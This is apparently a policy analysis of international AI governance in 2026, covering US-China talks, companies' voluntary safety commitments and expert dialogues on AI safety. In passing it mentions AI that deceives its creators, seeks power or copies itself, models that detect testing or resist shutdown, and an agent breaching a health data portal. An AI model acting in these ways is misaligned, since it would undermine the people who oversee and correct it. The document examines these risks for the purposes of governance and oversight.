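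The day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule would apply even to a drone choosing a single target, whereas the second would let autonomous weapons select every target once a general had approved the offensive.

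According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The Chinese account was compatible with it but much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech outlet Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Beijing may have agreed to what Bessent described, or Xi may have made a general remark that Bessent reported as a rule.

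Trump told reporters on the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies, and noted that he gave no content, date or method. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) did not define the guardrails either, and they could be anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to the incident channel under another name.

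| Meeting | Both governments wrote | One government reported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | Its own complaints about the other | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | No published checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China: a dialogue between governments | First session in September |
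| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | US: shared use of the term "super intelligence" | Channel not working in mid-November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | US: humans involved in major military operations, "joint guardrails"; China: more cooperation on AI | No details published |

This record is too short to show whether either country keeps its promises about AI. The nuclear statement is two years old, but nobody outside the two governments could easily detect a breach. Even perfect compliance would prove little if neither country had wanted to do what it promised not to do. The incident channel will be a better test once it works, because an embarrassed government will have a reason to stay silent. The other government would discover this only if the incident came out some other way. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans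 in charge of military AI* observed in late November that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

### New chip controls three days earlier

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American AI chips in overseas data centres, where the companies had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not buy. China threatened countermeasures the next day. The presidents met anyway on 19 November, and in its account of the meeting China called for coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

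The two governments can evidently compete and cooperate in the same week. Bessent argued that competition and cooperation don't affect each other. He wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said that keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition. The promises made so far are indeed separate from competition, because they don't oblige any developer in either country to slow down or reveal anything valuable. A shared limit on the training of very capable models would be much harder to keep separate, because the country in front would give up part of its lead.

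Safety talks can also help the United States compete with China. Former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less in the talks.

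Trump was hostile to wider rules throughout. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had written after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These statements conflict less with joint guardrails than they seem to, because in a deal with one rival Washington can veto any wording and can stop taking part without leaving an organisation.

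### The case for a core of two

Because only two governments need to agree, they can move quickly. In the earlier example of a consensus rule, ten members agreed on 35% of drafts, whereas two would agree on 81%. In 2026, the first session came four months after the Beijing summit, and the two governments jointly committed to the incident channel less than a week after the American proposal. By comparison, the parties to the autonomous weapons talks have taken more than twelve years to get roughly as far as an outline.

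Coverage would also be high from the first day. Two governments can discuss a serious incident without showing the details to thirty others, which matters when a report might reveal how to break into a power grid. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

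However, talks between two rivals that distrust each other's proposals can stall as easily as talks in a large body, and the United States and China have reached only modest agreements. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thought China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks, but he thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for now. Both may be right, since a government that feels ahead can be comfortable with talks but have little desire to accept binding limits.

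The United States and China can settle some things that larger groups can't, but so far these have been general principles and plans for further contact. The A Coruña principles on military AI are far more detailed than anything Trump and Xi are said to have discussed, but neither country endorsed them. The two countries have not yet agreed to the same detailed text on AI.

### The case against it

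Other countries face the dangers of American and Chinese AI but have no seat in these talks. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, because neither government would have had to inform it. Rubio said "We don't work for other countries" when asked about the AI talks.

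The two governments could also agree to do very little. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks that week were more cautious, so Trump may have misdescribed his position. But if both leaders do want this, no other government would be part of the talks to object. A larger body would at least include governments with no frontier developers to protect.

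Defenders of a small core can reply that it could grow, since the IAEA also began with a few drafters. But Washington and Beijing disagree about whether an AI arrangement should grow that way. In September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new arrangement, which looked closer to American ideas, could serve as a framework for global governance. The spokesperson answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. China treats the bilateral dialogue as an addition to a global system, while the United States accepts the dialogue partly because it is not a global system. The Chinese scholar Xue Lan, who helps lead China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

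These deals also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble while both men were in charge. Trump has about two years left in office. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the last change of president, and 28 months passed before the two governments held another session. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to settle disputes without the presidents. By that standard, the working incident channel that officials promised in September would be more valuable than another friendly meeting.

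Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The summit would be an obvious place to put the guardrails in writing and show them to the other members, but any text is more likely to come from the two presidents alone, because the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

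## Developers with different aims in joint commitments

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that would constrain the companies building advanced AI, but the companies have made commitments of their own, some of which include developers from both countries. The table gives membership as of June 2025 for the Frontier Model Forum, December 2025 for the Seoul commitments and September 2026 for the EU code.

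| Commitment | Who joined | Notable absentees | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, mostly American | xAI, all Chinese companies | Testing, security, public reporting | No official body |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 6 American companies | xAI, all foreign companies | Fund and join shared safety work | The Forum, before admission |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, 3 of them Chinese | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework, stop if risks stay too high | No official body |
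| AI Industry Alliance commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | All foreign companies | Testing, transparency, safety teams | The organisers plan to |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Ways to comply with the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 American companies | Microsoft, Amazon | Internal controls, outside review | An auditor for each company |

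### Seoul: who published and who did not

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below that threshold. The companies promised more than the governments did, since ministers at the same summit only planned to identify thresholds.

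Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others before the summit. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic.

The signatories' frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original signatories had not done everything they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that tests AI models, included twelve published frameworks by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six signatories, including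 all three Chinese ones, had published nothing.

Nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework, compared with three of the nine others. The three Chinese signatories without one are too few to support a conclusion about Chinese companies in general, and France's Mistral and the American company Inflection had no framework either.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were possible without any new science.

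All twelve signatories with a framework scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate, although the Seoul promise centered on the level of risk that would be intolerable. Most described that level with words like "severe", which a company can interpret as it likes. If the eight signatories without a framework counted as zero, the median score for all twenty would be between 8% and 18%.

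These grades are for documents, and a company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or much less. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. But outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they can't interpret. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors. If two rival developers may each relax a safeguard because the other has done so, both can end up with weak safeguards without breaking their own policies.

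### The Chinese pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance has hundreds of members, and New America's *Translation* calls it a "pseudo-official organization" because it was launched by institutions led by a think tank of the Chinese industry ministry. Some of its recommendations have later become regulation, so Chinese companies probably don't treat them as purely voluntary.

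Singer compared the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments and found much of the text similar and some of it identical. Both sets of signatories promised to have people attack their models to find severe threats, to disclose capabilities and limitations, and to make someone in the company responsible for safety. The Chinese commitments cover data security and open-source models more fully, but they do not focus on red lines, the levels of risk at which a company would have to stop. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to appear to be restraining an industry it was counting on for growth.

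A second version followed in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reported that the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI, and that the organisers would implement it through disclosure and testing. DeepSeek and other large signatories have reportedly described how they carried out the first version. Their accounts would be more useful if someone outside the alliance had checked them.

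The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, thinks Western readers have mistaken a shared vocabulary for agreement. A Chinese standard published in March 2025 lists 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standard. When the project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and praised government policy instead.

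The warning applies less to tests of a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, because a company can censor its chatbot and still run those tests carefully. Some of the 31 risks also match international ones.

### A club with a conduct test

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

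None of these conditions concerns political values, and a Chinese developer could in principle meet them, but all six members were American. One reason may be that developers don't trust a foreign rival with the information members share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying capabilities. If a member shares a working method for getting past its model's safeguards, a competitor can use it to protect its own model, but someone could also use it to attack the model of the member that shared it.

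### Full, partial and refused signatures in Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it obeys the AI Act by following the code. One that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, "demonstrate compliance through other means". A company that refuses to sign therefore gives up some legal certainty.

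Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter, and doesn't explain the difference. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but many of the rest are small European companies that don't build anything near the frontier, so which companies signed matters more than how many.

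The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) reported that xAI would sign only the last. If the EU had required companies to accept the whole code or none of it, xAI might not have signed at all. Dividing the code into chapters kept a frontier developer in the part that matters most for catastrophic risk, and separate treaties might do the same for states.

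Meta refused to sign the European code. Its global affairs chief said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Yet Meta had published a framework under the Seoul commitments, and in 2026 it joined the White House accord. Mistral signed the European code but had not published a Seoul framework by December 2025. Whether a company signs seems to depend at least as much on who can enforce the text as on the company's view of risk.

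Legislators have also begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Signatories of the EU code that build the most advanced models must give the AI Office a framework. Californian law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. These duties give the promises some force, but they also reward vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break.

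### Whether signing changes anything

The most detailed check on companies' conduct covers the earlier White House commitments, which the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public evidence that each company had done what each indicator described, counting only material the company itself had released before the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of companies and indicators, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

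The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure is possible, since no company got full marks.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Other scores were too high, because companies that make no images or audio received full marks for labelling them.

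Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else, and the first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. These are almost the same finding, because the first seven were Inflection and the six companies that later became Forum members. Inflection scored only 37%, which is a small hint that signing early did not by itself produce good conduct. Forum membership directly earned some companies a point, but one point out of thirty explains little of the gap between members and non-members.

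Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign were already doing more of what the commitments required. This seems likely, and their data can't rule it out because they scored only companies that had signed, and only once. If signatories had risen from 60% to 70% while other companies rose from 30% to 40%, the signatories would be 30 points ahead even though the pledge had no effect. To measure its effect, researchers would need scores from before the signing and a comparison with similar companies that never signed.

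There is slightly better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. Companies started publishing frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and OpenAI adopted its own that year, so the pledge did not cause those. Other companies first published frameworks after signing, but by then European and Californian legislators were moving towards requiring them, so these companies might have written them anyway.

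### Waiting for the others

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and stressed that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

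The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected objections to AI companies asking Washington to stop their work, including that the companies could stop it themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the usual reply, that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

Suppose two developers each get 3 if both race and 6 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 3 instead of 6. Each would gladly accept a rule that bound them both but would not bind itself first.

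If both came to think that the danger made racing ahead alone worth no more than 5, each would prefer to slow down provided the other did too. They would still need a way to check whether the other had slowed down, because a developer that slowed down alone would get 0. The same reasoning applies between American developers as a group and Chinese developers as a group, which is presumably why the letter asked for an international effort.

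A developer can also want its rivals bound for competitive advantage. A pause that froze every company in place would suit the leader, while the companies behind it would prefer a limit that only the leader had reached. Rules with high fixed costs are easier for a rich company to bear. Outsiders can't identify a developer's motive from its public statements, since a developer worried about safety and one seeking an advantage would both ask for the same law.

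Lawfare, a website on national security law, described one developer's statement that it was prepared to halt its most important products if its competitors verifiably did the same. Such an offer requires nothing of the developer while nobody can verify a halt, and it becomes a real commitment only when a rival might meet the condition.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. A company can go first more easily with evaluators than with a slowdown, because admitting them doesn't give a competitor the lead. The evaluators might also provide the checks that a conditional pause needs. How much they can provide will depend on what they may see, who pays them and whether they can publish something the company dislikes. Pledges by two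 American companies also give a Chinese developer no reason to believe the evaluators, unless that developer can help choose them or send its own.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

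The accord addresses a gap, since Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Six audits by different methods would make it hard to tell which company is weakest, and a company that expected a bad report could look for a more lenient auditor. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might fix this.

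### What competitors may lawfully agree

Competitors who meet to set standards also have to worry about competition law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a newly discovered weakness in a model should be fairly safe, but an agreement to stop training new models looks a lot like limiting output.

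The law can affect companies even if they never lose a case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the laboratories about attracting regulators' attention, and records that Anthropic has asked for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that experts and lawyers from the member companies spent the previous year defining what they could share.

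An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four ways for developers to pause when tests reveal a dangerous capability. They could each decide separately to pause under public pressure, or they could agree with each other to pause. They could also hire a single auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Finally, a law could require them to test and pause. The two agreements are the most exposed to competition law. Separate decisions are legally safer but leave every developer afraid of pausing alone. A law removes both problems if legislators will pass one.

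This partly answers the critics who said that the companies behind the July letter could stop by themselves. Each company can stop alone, but they may not be free to agree to stop together, and only an agreement would remove the fear of losing the lead.

Lawfare published a proposal for the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, and for Congress to protect defined kinds of cooperation from lawsuits through safe harbours. A safe harbour for sharing vulnerabilities seems hard to object to. One for joint pauses would need more care, because a few large companies could use it to keep out a new competitor. American guidance also wouldn't protect developers from European or Chinese regulators, so a pause between American and Chinese developers would need several governments' approval.

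### A vote, a hearing or only duties

A government body on AI safety could make companies members, admit them as observers, or only regulate them. Companies have different roles in existing arrangements. They run the Frontier Model Forum, and the White House accord leaves them to agree on standards. In Europe, thirteen independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the EU's AI Office to discuss how to apply it.

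An obvious objection to membership is that companies would write their own rules, and the low scores for risk tolerance show that the rules they write alone tend to be weak. Membership would also upset the balance between states. If each of the twenty Seoul signatories had a vote, American companies would have eleven, in addition to the United States' own vote. China might reasonably ask for votes for its seventeen companies, and countries without a large developer would have even less influence than they do now.

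Defenders of company membership reply that developers know things governments don't, including what their unreleased models can do and which safeguards have failed. This is true, and companies don't automatically share this knowledge. Among sixteen companies, Wang and colleagues found evidence of sharing non-public information with the US government only for OpenAI and Anthropic. A body that didn't work closely with developers might write tests that were out of date before anyone used them.

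Companies can supply what they know without having a vote. As observers, they could explain their methods and point out which rules wouldn't work, and governments could separately require them to report incidents and open their models to testing. Some rules would still be weaker than they should be, because a company can exaggerate how hard a safeguard is to implement and officials may be unable to tell. Evaluators with their own access to the models would be better able to notice this.

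OpenAI has proposed a global AI body whose members would be governments rather than developers. In May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led body that included China. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US government's AI testing centre with safety institutes in other countries.

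The idea suits OpenAI because it would subject Chinese competitors to rules that OpenAI has no power to impose on them. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but it would require concessions that neither government has offered. Washington would have to let China into a group of evaluators that has always excluded it, and Beijing, which wants the UN at the centre, would have to accept American leadership. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards but expected little more, because they still had to protect themselves from each other.

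## Scientific panels, expert dialogues and opinion surveys

Rival governments may find it easier to agree on the dangers of AI than on rules for dealing with them. Since 2023, scientists from China, the United States and other countries have looked for common ground in a large government-commissioned report and two series of meetings. They have agreed on a good deal, but many of the same people took part in all three, so the three are not independent evidence.

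### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and the assessment's second full edition came out in February 2026. The British government commissioned the assessment and its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, told China Daily that when the work began there was little consensus on "what the actual technical realities of the technology were".

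More than 30 independent writers drafted the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outside specialists reviewed early versions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The full draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, to the panel (Australia's Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*). The panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers decided what to do with it, so the governments that nominated panel members could not veto any of the text.

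At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes the summary hard for them to disown later, but it also lets any government delay it over wording. The International AI Safety Report is written more freely and quickly, with two full editions published in about a year, but no government has to accept its findings.

When experts disagree, the writers describe the range of views and the gaps in the evidence. For instance, they consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The panel members only commented, so being listed doesn't mean they accept every finding.

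The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected, but it leaves the choice to governments. This restraint probably makes the project possible, since nominees from China and the European Union can agree that a safeguard fails in tests without agreeing on who should have to fix it.

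The 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first had covered. According to Brookings (2026), the aim was to concentrate on frontier risks and to complement the UN's new scientific panel, whose first report informed the Geneva dialogue in July. The narrower scope may also have made agreement easier, because political systems differ greatly over privacy.

Twenty-nine states, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The states were Mexico, New Zealand and every country that endorsed the Bletchley declaration, including China, except the United States. The United States had backed the first edition, but after its officials commented on drafts of the second, it declined to support the final version and did not publicly explain why.

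China's part in the work was also limited. Two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were senior advisers, but only one listed writer worked for a Chinese organisation, the consultancy Concordia AI. The 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but no Chinese company. The writers therefore had less help from Chinese developers, whose practices outsiders know least about.

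Little suggests that the shared evidence changed what governments would sign. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that praised model testing and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Later that month, his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration mentioned neither safety nor risk.

### Five dialogues and their red lines

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) do make recommendations. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell started these private meetings in October 2023, and each meeting has ended with a joint statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

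| Dialogue | Main points agreed |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
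| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, an international body to coordinate standards |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Some of these points are far more demanding than anything in the summit declarations. The Venice signatories wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. They also suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. This condition resembles the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol.

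The London signatories also predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now. Unlike most claims in joint statements, this one can be checked, in the spring of 2027.

Some signatories came from outside academia. Those who signed the Beijing statement included the former diplomat Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. The Shanghai signatories included an Anthropic researcher and two managers from the state think tank that leads China's AI Industry Alliance. After both meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. According to the organisers, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though officials would be unlikely to tell their guests anything else.

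Any effect on policy is hard to trace. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements in its footnotes, which shows only that the agency knew of them. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines two months before the company signed the Seoul commitments. The dialogue may have encouraged the company to sign, or the company may have joined both for the same reason. Zhipu later missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework.

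The timing in Shanghai also suggests that the dialogue may have had some influence. The AI Industry Alliance added frontier risks and international cooperation to its safety commitments in the same month that two of its working-group leaders signed the Shanghai statement. But the alliance had probably drafted the new version before the meeting. According to MIRI, China's main AI standards committee listed deception as a model risk in September 2026 and covered reports of models resisting shutdown. The Shanghai signatories had similar worries, but the committee drew on industry reports that it could have read without any dialogue.

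### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has organised two meetings to agree on research priorities, in April 2025 and May 2026. Each had more than 100 participants, who came from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft alongside contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also contributed, but no American government body appears on the list.

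The contributors arranged the research under four headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. The last was new in 2026. They gave particular priority to three problems:

- preventing and surviving misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and biological weapons;
- making models safer when anyone can download them, since these were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
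- testing and controlling systems that can tell when someone is testing them, or that undermine human control.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. The first, "least privilege", is that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Others cover records that an auditor can check and ways to interrupt an agent while it is working.

The second priority is relevant to the disagreement between Fu and Bengio over open release. Contributors from Chinese companies that publish their models put their names to a document that recommends testing for deliberate misuse before release, including by retraining the model to do harm. But the document recommends this as a direction for research, so Alibaba could fully support it and still publish its next model without such a test.

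The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists topics that many researchers think worthwhile, which is a limited form of consensus. The organisers synthesised existing research agendas, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments, then circulated a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. It's easy to agree on a list of topics if nobody has to give up a favourite. Agreeing on how to divide a fixed budget between them would have been harder.

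The contributors exclude policy research from their scope, yet in the summary they ask the leaders of the AI powers to agree to share information and cooperate on research. They also want "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" because, they say, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If they are right, more agreement on research would not have helped much in those cases.

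### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its main function was to represent China in international discussions, including with foreign safety institutes, and it also advised the government. Unlike the original British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models itself.

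Its legal authority is much less clear. Fu, one of its leading figures, wrote that it was "established with government support" and was equivalent to other countries' institutes. Singer and colleagues found the claim of support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. The network structure spared the government from choosing one institution over its competitors, which may be why officials preferred it.

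This makes the association an awkward partner for a government institute. If its representatives agree to a testing method, foreign officials can't tell whether the Chinese government is committed to using it or whether well-connected professors have only promised to recommend it. The association would also need its member institutions to carry out any joint test. A foreign institute that shared a sensitive finding would want to know which universities, companies and ministries would see it.

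An official institute doesn't automatically solve these problems. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's government institute early access to their models until October 2026. The Chinese association's loose status can be useful, because its members can explore an idea without committing Beijing to it. Foreign institutes could reasonably discuss public testing methods with it now and ask for a written mandate before sharing anything sensitive.

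The association is also the best evidence that international scientific contact can affect institutions. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to Bletchley and other international forums helped those scientists present safety as a legitimate subject for policy, and the first foreign institutes gave them a model to adapt. However, Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The association may therefore have given China a better voice abroad without making Chinese developers more careful.

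### What the public says about rivals

Surveys can reach people who would never attend such a meeting, but they seldom cover sharing AI rules with a named rival. The Pew Research Center came close in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), when it asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. These results may be discouraging for an arrangement led by the United States or China, but they don't show whether people who distrust China as a regulator would rather keep it out of a common body or include it so that others can check on it.

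The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws. Those figures probably overstate support for a real agreement, since the questions didn't mention any rival or what an agreement would require giving up.

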